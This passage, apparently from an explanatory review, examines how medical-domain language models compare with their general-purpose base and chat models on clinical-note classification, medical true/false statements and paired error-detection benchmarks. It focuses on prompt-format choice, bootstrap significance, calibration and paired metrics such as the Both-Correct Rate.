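The team wrote one default prompt format and generated ten more at random from a set of layout rules. All 11 formats contain the same question but differ in details such as whether the options come under the heading "Options" or "Choices", whether the option letters are in round or square brackets, and whether a colon or a dash follows a heading. For each model and task, the team tried the formats on labelled validation examples, kept the most accurate one and used it on a separate test set. For medical models with a published format for these questions, such as BioMistral,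 the team used that format instead.

Each model answered in two ways. With free output, it wrote whatever text was most probable, and the team searched the reply for one of the answers. A reply that matched several answers counted as wrong, because a model may just repeat the list of options. With restricted output, the model could only choose among the option letters.

The team then calculated the difference in accuracy between the two models of a pair:

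d = (1/N) × sum over i of (m_i − g_i)

Here N is the number of test questions, m_i is 1 if the medical model answered question i correctly and 0 if not, and g_i is the same for the general-purpose base model. The team used the bootstrap to estimate how far chance could explain the difference. They drew N questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculated d, and did this 10,000 times. The result counted as a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of these values lay entirely above zero, a loss if they lay entirely below zero, and a tie otherwise.

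Suppose two models classify 350 notes. The medical model alone classifies about 40 correctly, and the base model alone about 30. On the rest, both are right or both are wrong. The medical model leads by 2.9 percentage points, but the interval runs from roughly −2 to +8, which includes zero, so the result is a tie. If the counts were 45 and 25, the lead would be 5.7 points and the interval would run from about 1 to 10, so the medical model would win.

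Two tied models may therefore not be equally good. If they differ on a fifth of the texts, as in this example, a model needs a lead of about 5 points to win with 350 texts, more than 8 points with 105 texts, and only 1.5 points with 3,300.

### Four questions about full-length notes

Eight of the datasets use clinical notes. The four that most resemble how a hospital would use the models come from a 2008 i2b2 research challenge on detecting obesity and related diseases in patients' notes. For each dataset, the models had to decide whether a note shows one condition: asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity. Each test set contains 334 to 358 notes. The models received the notes in full and almost unprocessed, so they had to find the relevant line themselves.

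The other four use shorter or more heavily prepared text. In MedNLI, which was also used to test Me-LLaMA, the model must identify how two statements relate. EHRNoteQA has multiple-choice questions about patients' records. In the last two, CASI and MIMIC-III, the model must identify the meaning of an abbreviation in a short passage.

Meditron-7B could only process about 2,000 tokens, so the team left this model and its base out of EHRNoteQA and the four i2b2 tasks. This leaves 75 comparisons without solved examples. The medical models won 28% of them, tied in 36% and lost 36%. The table shows the number of wins, ties and losses, in that order:

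| Medical model | Base model | Free output | Restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama 2 70B | 7 / 1 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Med42-v1-70B | Llama 2 70B | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 0 / 1 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 / 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 / 1 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 2 / 1 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 2 / 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 3 |
| Med42-v2-8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3 / 4 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 2 |
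| Med42-v2-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 1 / 5 / 2 | 1 / 6 / 1 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0 / 6 / 2 | 0 / 6 / 2 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 1 / 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 7 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 / 0 / 8 | 4 / 1 / 3 |
| All | | 21 / 27 / 27 | 26 / 28 / 21 |

The published percentages for Med42-v1 with restricted output add up to only 87.5%. The overall totals imply that the missing result is a loss.

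With free output, only Clinical-Camel, Med42-v1 and Med42-v2-8B won more often than they lost. Clinical-Camel and Med42-v1 account for 13 of the 21 wins, and the other eight models together have 8 wins, 24 ties and 27 losses. Chance alone can't explain this many differences. Jeong and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, so about four of the 75 comparisons would have come out as a win or a loss even if no medical model differed from its base.

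Results varied most on the four i2b2 tasks. Clinical-Camel and Med42-v1 gained around 20 percentage points or more, while Meditron-70B, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM tended to do worse than their base models. All four tasks use the same collection of notes, so a model that performs poorly on this kind of document can score below its base model on all four for that reason alone.

Without solved examples, only three of the ten medical models interpreted abbreviations more accurately than their base models on CASI, and only two did on MIMIC-III. Medical training could be expected to help with this task, since a model that has read millions of medical articles should know what "MS" can mean. The team averaged accuracy over the different abbreviations so that common ones did not dominate.

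### What restricting the output changes

Meditron-70B lost six of eight comparisons with the model it was built from when it could write freely. When it could only choose a letter, it won one, lost one and tied six. Its results on the exam-style questions also improved with this restriction, from no wins and 38.5% losses to 30.8% wins and 23.1% losses. Most of the apparent harm from its medical training therefore came from how it wrote its answers. A hospital that searches free replies for "yes" or "no" would find that the medical model performs worse, but it would find little difference between the two models if it restricted their output.

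BioMedGPT-LM is a more extreme case. With free output it lost all eight comparisons, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant, but with restricted output it won four of them. Jeong and colleagues attributed this partly to how few details its developers had published on prompting it.

Restricting the output did not always favour the medical model, and BioMistral's losses rose from four to seven. Across all ten pairs, the medical models went from slightly behind to slightly ahead, winning 34.7% of comparisons and losing 28%, but they still did not win in about two thirds of them.

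### Conversation or medical knowledge

Clinical-Camel, Med42-v1 and Meditron-70B were all built from Llama 2 70B, which had no instruction tuning. Clinical-Camel's training data included general chatbot conversations, 20,000 PubMed articles and 4,000 exam questions. Med42-v1's included medical question sets, general conversations and flash cards. Meditron-70B was trained mostly on research papers and on no conversations, and it won none of its eight comparisons.

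Jeong and colleagues suspect that conversational training explains much of the two medical models' advantage over Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B may not reliably give a suitable answer without examples in the prompt, so a model trained to answer questions can beat it without knowing more medicine. If so, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 might have done as well as the two medical models, but the team did not test it at 70B.

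Their other results partly test whether the two winners had only learned to write answers in the right form. If so, restricting the output should have erased the lead, but both models still won seven of eight comparisons. However, conversational training may do more than fix the format, because a model that has learned to follow requests may also be better at keeping to the question after 3,000 tokens of notes.

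Clinical-Camel's lead over its base model disappeared when the prompt included three solved examples, which show a base model what to do. On the three tasks with short enough texts, Clinical-Camel tied with its base model once and scored lower twice with free output. Med42-v1 scored higher than its base model twice and tied once. The i2b2 notes were too long for this test, so it did not measure how examples affect the 20-point gains there.

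After fine-tuning on labelled data, both models tied with Llama 2 on all eight tasks. Across all pairs, 68 of the 75 comparisons were ties, and the medical models won five and lost two. On exam-style questions, fine-tuned medical models kept an average lead of only 1.6 percentage points over their base models.

The clearest evidence comes from the five pairs whose base model was already instruction-tuned. With free output, the medical models beat their base models in 5 comparisons, tied in 18 and lost in 17, with BioMedGPT-LM accounting for 8 of the losses. Medical training therefore rarely helped with clinical notes when the base model could already follow instructions. The conversational explanation fits Clinical-Camel well but Med42-v1 less well, because Med42-v1 kept part of its lead when the prompt included solved examples.

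It is less certain why so much medical text adds so little. Jeong and colleagues point out that almost all the medical models relied on PubMed, which is often included in common training collections for general-purpose models. The base models may therefore have learned most of this material before anyone adapted them.

### How the choice of prompt decides the winner

In their 2024 paper, Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison with one change. They chose the best prompt for the medical model only and gave the same prompt to the base model. These are the results for Meditron-7B on 13 sets of exam-style questions, without solved examples:

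| Output | Prompt | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Best for Meditron, used for both | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Free | Best for each model | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Restricted | Best for Meditron, used for both | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Restricted | Best for each model | 3 | 10 | 0 |

With free output, Meditron-7B won 76.9% of the comparisons when both models used the prompt that worked best for Meditron, and none when each model used the prompt that worked best for it. The models, questions and scoring were the same in both cases. A developer who tunes a prompt for a new model and then tests the old model with the same prompt can report a large improvement that comes entirely from the prompt.

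With restricted output, the pattern reverses. Meditron won three comparisons when each model had its own prompt and only one when both used Meditron's, although the base model should do at least as well with a prompt chosen for it. This is probably because the prompt selection was unreliable. Nine of the 13 question sets had between 11 and 33 validation questions, and the best of 11 prompt formats on so few questions may not be the best on the test. Most of the restricted results were ties, so the format seems to have mainly affected whether the models wrote a usable answer.

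The differences between the formats can be trivial, even when the instructions and options are identical. On questions about clinical knowledge, the best format for Clinical-Camel put asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while the best one for Llama 2 70B put hash signs before the word and a colon after it. With three solved examples, Jeong and colleagues found that Clinical-Camel won none of its exam-style comparisons with Llama 2 70B and lost 36.4% when each model had its own format and examples. When both models used Clinical-Camel's format and examples, it won 54.5% and lost none.

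Ignoring chance inflates the results further. When the team used the medical model's prompt for both models and counted every difference in accuracy, however small, as a win or a loss, the medical models' win rate without solved examples rose from 9% to 74.2% on exam-style questions and from 28% to 60% on clinical notes. Two equally good models would each win about half the time if there were no ties, so 60% is a smaller advantage than it seems.

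In their overview of earlier work, Jeong and colleagues report that none of the ten models' developers had tested whether their improvements were statistically significant. Meditron's developers had at least compared it with its base model and varied the solved examples, and they reported a small lead for the 70B version with five examples. When Jeong and colleagues used three examples and a separate prompt for each model, Meditron-70B had no wins, nine ties and four losses with free output. This does not directly refute the earlier figures, because the number of examples and some of the question sets differed, but the team also could not reliably reproduce Meditron's performance with the published prompt format.

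### How far the results apply to hospitals

The prompt search needs labelled data. For each i2b2 task, the team chose the prompt format using 111 to 115 labelled notes, and they acknowledge that this may be impossible in a truly zero-shot setting. A hospital can do the same if it labels about a hundred notes. Otherwise it has to pick a format without testing it, and may then see a gap between two models that a different format would close or reverse.

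Asking "(A) yes or (B) no" also makes classification resemble an exam. In Cook and Song's experiment with general text, accuracy was lower when letters replaced meaningful labels, and the drop may differ between medical and base models. The i2b2 tests also excluded notes of more than 3,000 tokens, a limit that would exclude many of the residents' notes in Grattan's intensive care study.

For the i2b2 tasks, Jeong and colleagues reported only accuracy, so two models with the same number of errors get the same score even if one mostly misses patients and the other mostly raises false alarms. They did not measure calibration.

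All the base models date from 2023 and 2024. Current general-purpose models are far stronger and have less trouble with answer formats, which removes one source of both the gains and the losses in this study. Some newer medical models do beat their base models, for example at finding errors in clinical notes. The team also did not test Me-LLaMA, which was trained on hospital notes as well as instruction-tuned. The results are good evidence that training on more PubMed text helps little, but they don't show whether training on clinical notes helps.

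### Medical models against chat models

A hospital would rarely use a base model without instruction tuning. Its realistic choice is between a medical model and the ready-to-use chat version of a general-purpose one. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, made this comparison. They used 347 multiple-choice cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), 140 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), and several tasks with patient records. These are some of the accuracies:

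| Model | NEJM cases | JAMA cases | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 43.5% | 45.7% | 61.7% |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | 38.9% | 49.3% | 64.7% |
| Med42-70B | 56.5% | 52.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 64.3% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 30.0% | 17.9% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 74.6% | 65.0% | 79.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 74.1% | 66.4% | 80.9% |

The first three rows are relevant to the conversational explanation because Llama 2 has had instruction tuning here. Clinical-Camel no longer has a clear lead, as it is ahead on two tests and behind on one, by three to five points each time. Med42 is still ahead on all three, by 13 points on the NEJM cases. Instruction tuning in general can't explain Med42's lead, but its training on medical question sets may, since the journal cases are also multiple-choice questions. MedNLI is closer to note classification, but Med42's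 75.4% on it may come from a different version, because the study's results list Med42 among the Llama 3 models for that test and among the Llama 2 models elsewhere.

OpenBioLLM-8B's results depend heavily on which model it is compared with. It did better than Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning in two of the eight comparisons on clinical notes and worse in three. It scored 29 points below Meta's instruction-tuned version on MedNLI and was even further behind on the journal cases. The first result indicates what the medical training changed, while the second is more useful for choosing a model. At 70B, OpenBioLLM and Llama 3 Instruct scored nearly the same on all three tests.

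One weakness of the study is that Dorfner and colleagues did not search for the best prompt for each model, although they rearranged the prompt for three medical models that had given incomprehensible replies. One of these, Meditron-7B, scored 2.4% on MedNLI, where guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. A score that low reflects a failure to answer more than a misunderstanding of the text. The team also compared BioMistral with version 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, but BioMistral's developers had started from version 0.1. Some of BioMistral's deficit may therefore come from the difference between the two Mistral versions.

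The title describes the data as unseen, but the journal cases were freely available online, and the team acknowledges that recent models may have been trained on them. Such training would not explain why a medical model does worse than its own base, since the medical model would have inherited anything the base learned from them.

Two tasks with patient records are closer to hospital work, and the medical models did poorly on both. In one part of LongHealth, a test that uses 20 fictional patient records, the model has to recognise that the record does not contain the requested information. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 91.7% and OpenBioLLM-70B scored 62.9%. For the 8B versions, the scores were 56.3% and 1.6%. A classifier with this weakness might report a diagnosis that the note never mentions. Not every medical model did worse than its general-purpose counterpart. JSL-MedMNX-7B, another adaptation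 of Mistral, scored 52.3%, against 42.5% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

The other task was to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, with more than 70,000 codes as possible labels. On exact matches, Llama 3 70B Instruct had an F1 of 19.7% and the medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, had 7.4%. About 94% of the codes that Llama 3 produced were valid, compared with 74% for OpenBioLLM. Neither model is accurate enough for unsupervised coding. The replies in these record tasks involved some randomness, so small differences between models mean little, but the differences here are large.

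### Fourteen classification datasets without prompt tuning

Nagar, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) tested classification directly in *LLMs are not Zero-Shot Reasoners for Biomedical Information Extraction*. They used no labelled examples, even to choose the prompt. They ran BioMistral-7B and the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 70B on 14 datasets with at most ten labels each, and restricted the output to valid labels. They scored the models by micro-F1, which pools the predictions for all labels before calculating F1, so common labels count for more.

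BioMistral averaged 36.5%, while the general-purpose models Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B averaged 34.9% and 40.3%. BioMistral's 1.6-point lead over Llama 2 7B, which is the same size, is not evidence that medical training helped, because BioMistral was built from Mistral, which was not tested.

Few of the texts resemble hospital notes. The datasets include research articles, tweets about illness in three languages, online conversations between doctors and patients, and patients' accounts of drug side effects. Two French datasets come closest to hospital text, and the task in both is to decide whether statements in clinical cases are negated or uncertain. The models beat random guessing on most datasets, but their average across all the datasets was no better than random guessing.

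Scores were also much higher on public datasets, at around 30%, than on restricted ones, at 12%. Nagar and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on some of the public data. The restricted datasets may simply be harder. But public models haven't been trained on a hospital's own notes either, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how these three models would perform on them.

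The team tried several ways of giving the models more help, and all of them lowered the average classification score. Requiring step-by-step reasoning before the answer reduced BioMistral's score from 36.5% to 31.3% and Llama 2 70B's from 40.3% to 35.9%. When the prompt also included related PubMed abstracts, the scores fell to 14.7% and 16.5%. The team suggests that irrelevant passages misled the models, and that classifying a text depends more on understanding the labels and the text's wording than on outside medical facts.

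## Meditron and Me-LLaMA judging medical statements true or false

Medical training should help most when a question depends only on medical facts. In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 language models whether short medical statements were true or false. The prompt contained no solved examples or patient's note. Meditron-7B and Me-LLaMA-13B, the two medical-domain models in the test, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT models and much better than open general-purpose models of up to 8 billion parameters. This is the most direct zero-shot comparison of these two models with general-purpose ones. The figures below come from the February 2025 version of the paper, which Li and colleagues revised in August.

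### From a knowledge base to a test

The statements come from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a knowledge base that joins many medical vocabularies. It contains more than 3.8 million concepts and 78 million links between them. Each link has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "muscle cramp", "may be prevented by" and "quinine salicylate".

The team used GPT-4o mini to pick out medical terms from existing collections of medical questions, then looked up the terms in UMLS. After removing duplicates and faulty entries, they had 5,820 links with about 200 kinds of relation. A language model drafted a sentence template for each relation, and human experts checked the templates. The team made true statements by filling the templates with the subject and object of a link. To make false ones, they replaced the object with a random one of the same type, for example one hormone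 with another. They did this three times for each link, so the dataset of 3,000 statements has three false statements for every true one.

GPT-4o mini misjudged both of these:

- **True:** "Gastrointestinal Tract is primary anatomic site of disease Extrahepatic Bile Duct Tubular Adenoma."
- **False:** "The multivitamin with minerals Calcium and Magnesium oral tablet contains the ingredient Lipitor."

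The first depends on whether a bile duct outside the liver counts as part of the gastrointestinal tract, which is partly a matter of how UMLS classifies organs. The second is clearly wrong, since Lipitor is a prescription drug for high cholesterol.

### Most models missed true statements

Accuracy on true statements is the same as sensitivity, and accuracy on false statements is the same as specificity. Li and colleagues reported both, averaged over each family of models. The last column adds balanced accuracy, which they did not calculate:

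| Model or family | Overall accuracy | On true statements | On false statements | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Me-LLaMA-13B | 83% | 79% | 85% | 82% |
| Meditron-7B | 82% | 74% | 84% | 79% |
| GPT (3 models) | 83% | 69% | 88% | 79% |
| Claude 3 (2 models) | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| Phi-3 (3 models) | 70% | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| Ministral-8B | 71% | 48% | 79% | 64% |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | 68% | 39% | 77% | 58% |
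| Qwen2.5 (3 models) | 59% | 46% | 63% | 55% |

Always answering "false" would give an overall accuracy of 75%. All eleven open general-purpose models scored lower, and the best, a version of Phi-3, reached 72%. Judged by balanced accuracy, most still did better than guessing. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, did not, as it accepted 12% of the true statements and 18% of the false ones.

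The family averages combine models of very different sizes. The Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters lower that family's average. But even the two 8B versions, which are close in size to Meditron-7B, had balanced accuracies of 64% and 63%, about 15 points below Meditron's.

Every model family except Claude 3 did worse on true statements than on false ones. Li and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards scepticism, perhaps because the models lack the medical knowledge to confirm a statement. If half the statements had been true, the Llama 3 models would have answered "false" about 69% of the time, compared with 55% for Meditron and 53% for Me-LLaMA.

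If a hospital asks whether the statement "this patient has diabetes" is true, a model biased toward answering "false" will tend to miss patients who have the disease. The same bias produces false alarms if the statement is "this message can wait", because "false" then means the message is urgent. A hospital would also have to check whether the bias appears when the model has a clinical note to read.

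For the single models, accuracy alone does not show whether a model tended to miss true statements or accept false ones. The published percentages fit a test of 100 true and 300 false statements, so the team seems to have scored only part of the dataset. On that basis, GPT-4o missed 36 true statements and accepted 25 false ones, while Meditron-7B missed 26 and accepted 47. Their balanced accuracies were 78% and 79%, so they separated true from false about equally well, but Meditron-7B answered "true" more readily.

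Since three quarters of the statements were false, overall accuracy favoured models that seldom answered "true". For any share p of true statements,

accuracy = p × (accuracy on true statements) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on false statements)

Me-LLaMA and the GPT models tied at 83% accuracy when a quarter of the statements were true. The tie depends on that ratio, which the team chose. Me-LLaMA would lead by 82% to 79% if half the statements were true, and the GPT models would lead by 86% to 84% if one in ten were.

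Sampling error also makes it hard to rank the leading models. With 100 true statements, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 percentage points for Me-LLaMA's sensitivity and between ±4 and ±5 points for its balanced accuracy. The differences in balanced accuracy among Me-LLaMA, Meditron and the GPT models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between these models and the Llama 3 models is much too large for that.

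### Some "false" statements may be true

Accuracy depended strongly on the type of term used as the statement's object. The models averaged 95% for proteins, 93% for clinical drugs, 55% for hormones and 41% for signs and symptoms. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to rare terms such as "asterixis", a flapping tremor of the hands. They found that terms from the low-accuracy types tended to appear less often in PubMed.

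Rare terms alone do not explain the result for signs and symptoms. A model that answered "false" whenever the terms were unfamiliar would get about 75% right. To average 41%, the models must have accepted at least 45% of the false statements about symptoms, and more if they got any true ones right. Accepting so many false statements is the opposite of their general bias.

Wrong labels may account for some of the models' errors. Many diseases share symptoms such as fever or fatigue, so a randomly chosen symptom may well belong to the disease in a statement labelled false. The team checked the false statements against their own 5,820 links and replaced the few that matched, but a statement missing from that list can still be true. A model that classified it as true would be marked wrong. This could make models with more medical knowledge look worse than they are, although nobody has measured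 how many labels are wrong.

### Calibration of the two medical models

Li and colleagues plotted calibration curves for the open models. They sorted predictions into 20 equal-width bands of predicted probability and compared the average probability in each band with the share of its statements that were true. A perfectly calibrated model would have every point on the diagonal.

Meditron-7B was overconfident at probabilities between about 0.4 and 0.8. Its calibration improved at higher probabilities but remained uneven. Me-LLaMA-13B was overconfident below 0.5, but its calibration curve stayed close to the diagonal from 0.5 upwards. Ministral-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini were erratic, overconfident in some probability bands and underconfident in others.

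Li and colleagues also call the two quantities "confidence" and "accuracy". But when a model chooses between two answers, its confidence in the chosen one can't normally be below 0.5, so the curves probably show the probability that a statement is true, as the team's formula implies. If so, overconfidence has different effects above and below 0.5. Suppose a model gives a group of statements a 30% probability of being true, and only 15% are true. It answers "false" to all of them and is right more often than its probabilities suggest. If it gives another group a 70% probability and only 50% are true, it answers "true" to all of them and half of its answers are wrong.

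Meditron's overconfidence is more serious than Me-LLaMA's for flagging cases because it extends to probabilities well above 50%. A hospital that flagged every case Meditron scored above 60% would get more false alarms than those probabilities implied. Me-LLaMA's probabilities were more useful in that range.

Even so, the curves are weak evidence. If they are based on the same 400 statements as the accuracies, each band contains 20 statements on average, and chance can move a plotted point by about 20 percentage points either way. Li and colleagues did not calculate ECE. They also plotted no curves for the GPT and Claude models, so their finding that medical models were better calibrated applies only to the comparison with small open models.

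### Adding reference text

The team then repeated the test with retrieval, which means searching a collection of texts and adding the best matches to the prompt. The collection consisted of the 5,820 links written out as sentences. These are the results with a keyword search:

| Model | True statements accepted, without → with reference text | False statements rejected, without → with reference text |
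|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% → 99% | 92% → 96% |
| Me-LLaMA-13B | 79% → 89% | 85% → 93% |
| Meditron-7B | 74% → 84% | 84% → 94% |
| Phi-3-mini (4K version) | 64% → 93% | 71% → 89% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% → 69% | 78% → 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% → 66% | 86% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50% → 96% | 58% → 14% |

Retrieval helped nearly every model, and the medical models lost most of their advantage. Phi-3-mini, a small general-purpose model, reached a balanced accuracy of 91%, the same as Me-LLaMA and slightly above Meditron's 89%. GPT-4o reached 97%. The smallest Qwen model got worse because it began to judge almost every statement true. Searching by meaning instead of keywords gave similar results, though both medical models did two to three points worse.

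These gains are larger than a hospital should expect from retrieval. The team had made the true statements from the same links, so the collection contained the answer to each one, often in nearly the same words. By contrast, adding PubMed abstracts lowered classification scores in Nagar and colleagues' experiments.

The retrieval test also resembles note classification, where the deciding fact is usually in the text the model is given and does not have to be recalled from training. When the fact was available, the two medical models had little or no lead over the better general-purpose ones. Real notes are harder, because the relevant line may be buried in pages of copied text.

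### Whether medical training made the difference

Li and colleagues did not test Llama 2, the base model of both Meditron and Me-LLaMA, so their results can't show how much the medical training contributed. Better instruction following is an unlikely explanation for the medical models' lead, since the open general-purpose models were all instruction-tuned and the two medical models apparently were not. Meditron-7B's score is therefore surprising, especially since it rarely gave a usable answer in Dorfner and colleagues' comparison.

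The published figures also conflict. The project page for *Fact or Guesswork?* gives Meditron-7B an accuracy of 66.8% without retrieval, while the paper gives 82%. The paper is more credible, because the page lists GPT-4o mini twice with different scores and describes the true and false statements as equal in number, although 75% are false. But if 66.8% is correct, Meditron did worse than it would have by always answering "false", so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

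Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and diverse evaluation of LLM medical knowledge mastery*, compared medical models with Llama 2 on statements drawn from UMLS, half of which were true. Their prompts contained five solved examples, so the test was not zero-shot. They first expressed each fact with one plain template, then in eight ways, by reversing the order ("disease B may be treated by drug A"), applying the fact to a patient, negating it, or combining these changes.

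| Accuracy with five examples | Plain template | Eight phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 76.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.0% | 63.8% |
| Meditron-70B | 79.4% | 64.7% |
| Med42-70B | 81.8% | 70.0% |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | 84.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.6% | 76.9% |

Meditron-70B did slightly worse than its base model, Llama 2, with the plain template and slightly better with the varied phrasings. Clinical-Camel and Med42, whose training included conversations, scored 6 to 8 points higher than Llama 2 on the varied phrasings. Llama 3 70B, a newer general-purpose model, beat all three medical models.

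This test did not include Meditron-7B, but the smaller models suggest how much a score can change without any medical training. Vicuna 7B, a Llama model trained on chatbot conversations, scored 20 points higher than Llama 2 7B with the plain template. A large gap between two models on true-or-false statements may therefore come from how well they use the information they learned in training, so it is risky to credit Meditron-7B's lead in Li's test to its medical training, even though that is a natural explanation.

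Negation caused the most difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues added negated versions to the plain and reversed statements, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 65.8% for Meditron-70B and from 77.4% to 65.8% for Llama 2 70B. Half the statements in the larger set were negated, so these figures imply accuracies of about 56% and 54% on the negated ones, barely above chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%. Clinical notes contain many negations, so this weakness is more relevant to hospitals than a gap in knowledge about rare hormones.

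*Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison by the same group, found a small benefit. It turned exam questions into pairs of statements, one true and one false, and again gave the models five examples. Its scores, reported on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, are converted here to ordinary accuracy. Meditron-70B scored 64.1% on statements from MedQA and 60.4% on those from MedMCQA, about two points more than Llama 2 70B on each. Its successor, Meditron3-70B, scored 77.4% and 70.6%, while Llama 3 70B scored 76.6% and 70.6%.

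The general-purpose reasoning models in that study scored much higher. DeepSeek-R1 reached 88.7% and 81.0%, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 88.3% and 78.8%. Both models date from early 2025 and are already old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the strongest general-purpose models that Li and colleagues tested, are even older, so Meditron-7B's tie with the GPT family is weak evidence of how it would compare with a current model.

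### Statements and patients' notes

Li's test uses short, complete statements about medicine in general, such as "quinine salicylate may prevent muscle cramp". To decide whether a note records diabetes, a model has to find information about one person in the note. A model can therefore do well on Li's test and still classify notes poorly. Meditron-70B did no better than its base model when Jeong and colleagues gave both full-length notes.

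In *MediEval*, Qu and Färber bring the two kinds of test closer together. They generate true and false medical statements from UMLS and other vocabularies and place them in the context of real hospital records from MIMIC-IV, so a statement can be correct as general medicine but wrong for the patient. The invented note with the stopped metformin has an error of this kind, because metformin is a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes.

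## Fifteen models looking for errors in clinical notes

To find a medical error in a note, a model needs medical knowledge and has to apply it to the patient. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models on this. Nearly every faulty note in their test is paired with a correct version that differs by one sentence, so a model that tends to give the same answer to every note will misjudge one of the two. Medical models beat their general-purpose counterparts in four of five comparisons, a much better record than in Jeong and colleagues' tests, but those four also missed more errors than their counterparts.

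### Faulty notes and their twins

In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) created the largest of the four test sets from MedQA exam questions. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote the right answer into the case description to make a correct note, and a wrong answer to make a faulty one. One faulty note describes a 23-year-old man who lost consciousness while pitching in a baseball game. Its diagnosis is aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, although the doctor heard no murmur. The diagnosis in the correct version is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

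For *MedErrBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made an English and a Chinese set from MedQA in a similar way. They used language models to rewrite the questions as notes, which clinicians then reviewed. The Japanese set comes from *MedRECT* (2025).

| Test set | Language | Notes | Notes with an error | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDEC | English | 597 | 311 | 286 |
| MedErrBench | English | 208 | 104 | 104 |
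| MedErrBench | Chinese | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| MedRECT | Japanese | 295 | 190 | 190 |

MEDEC does not list which faulty note goes with which correct one, so Zhang and Beheshti matched them by shared vocabulary and found no partner for 25 faulty notes. The Japanese set has only 105 correct notes, so some of them belong to several pairs.

The English and Chinese notes are tidy exam cases, without the copied text and shorthand of a real record. MEDEC also contains 488 real notes from Washington State hospitals, half of them with errors that medical students added, but Zhang and Beheshti did not use these notes.

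The five medical models were MedGemma 4B and 27B, UltraMedical 8B and 70B, and Microsoft's MediPhi 4B. The ten general-purpose models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families and had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. All 15 were instruction-tuned. Each prompt contained one note and no solved examples, and asked for a quotation of the faulty passage, a brief explanation of the reasoning, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no answer. Zhang and Beheshti analysed the answers and quotations but not the confidence scores, so their study provides no evidence on calibration.

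The study used two prompts. The neutral one asks for a standard review by a skilled doctor. The conservative one tells the model to flag only significant errors that the text clearly supports, and to prefer "no error" if the note is ambiguous. Each model ran twice with each prompt, once always choosing the most probable next token and once with some randomness. This makes four runs per model on each test set, or 240 in total.

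### The Both-Correct Rate

A model's answers on a pair have four possible outcomes:

- **Both right:** it flags the faulty note and clears the correct one.
- **Both flagged:** it reports an error in each note.
- **Both cleared:** it reports no error in either note.
- **Both wrong:** it clears the faulty note and flags the correct one.

The Both-Correct Rate is the share of pairs with the outcome "both right". Tossing a coin for every note would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

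A pair only counts if the model flags the faulty note, so the rate can't be higher than sensitivity. The model must also clear the correct note, so the rate can't be higher than specificity either:

Both-Correct Rate ≤ the smaller of sensitivity and specificity

Averaged over all runs, Gemma 3-4B, a small general-purpose model, flagged 94.2% of the faulty notes but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones. This limited its Both-Correct Rate to about 7% at most, and the actual rate was 4.6%.

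This problem doesn't show up in F1 scores. Gemma 3-4B had the highest average F1 of all 15 models on the MEDEC notes, about 0.68, but it was one of the models least able to tell a faulty note from a correct one. Flagging every note would have scored slightly higher, 0.685. UltraMedical 70B had the highest Both-Correct Rate on these notes, 24.3%, but an F1 of only 0.49.

Gemma 3-4B's balanced accuracy of 51% shows, without any paired evaluation, that the model tends to give one answer rather than discriminate. Zhang and Beheshti therefore go too far in arguing that only paired evaluation can separate the two at this level of accuracy. Pairs do add a direct check on whether changing the crucial sentence changes the model's answer.

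Thirteen of the 15 models had an average Both-Correct Rate below 25%. The exceptions were Qwen 3-32B, a general-purpose model, with 28.0%, and UltraMedical 70B, with 25.7%. Zhang and Beheshti describe the other 13 as below the level of random discrimination, but this doesn't mean that a coin would be better at finding errors. A coin also gets 25% of pairs exactly the wrong way round, and for any set of pairs,

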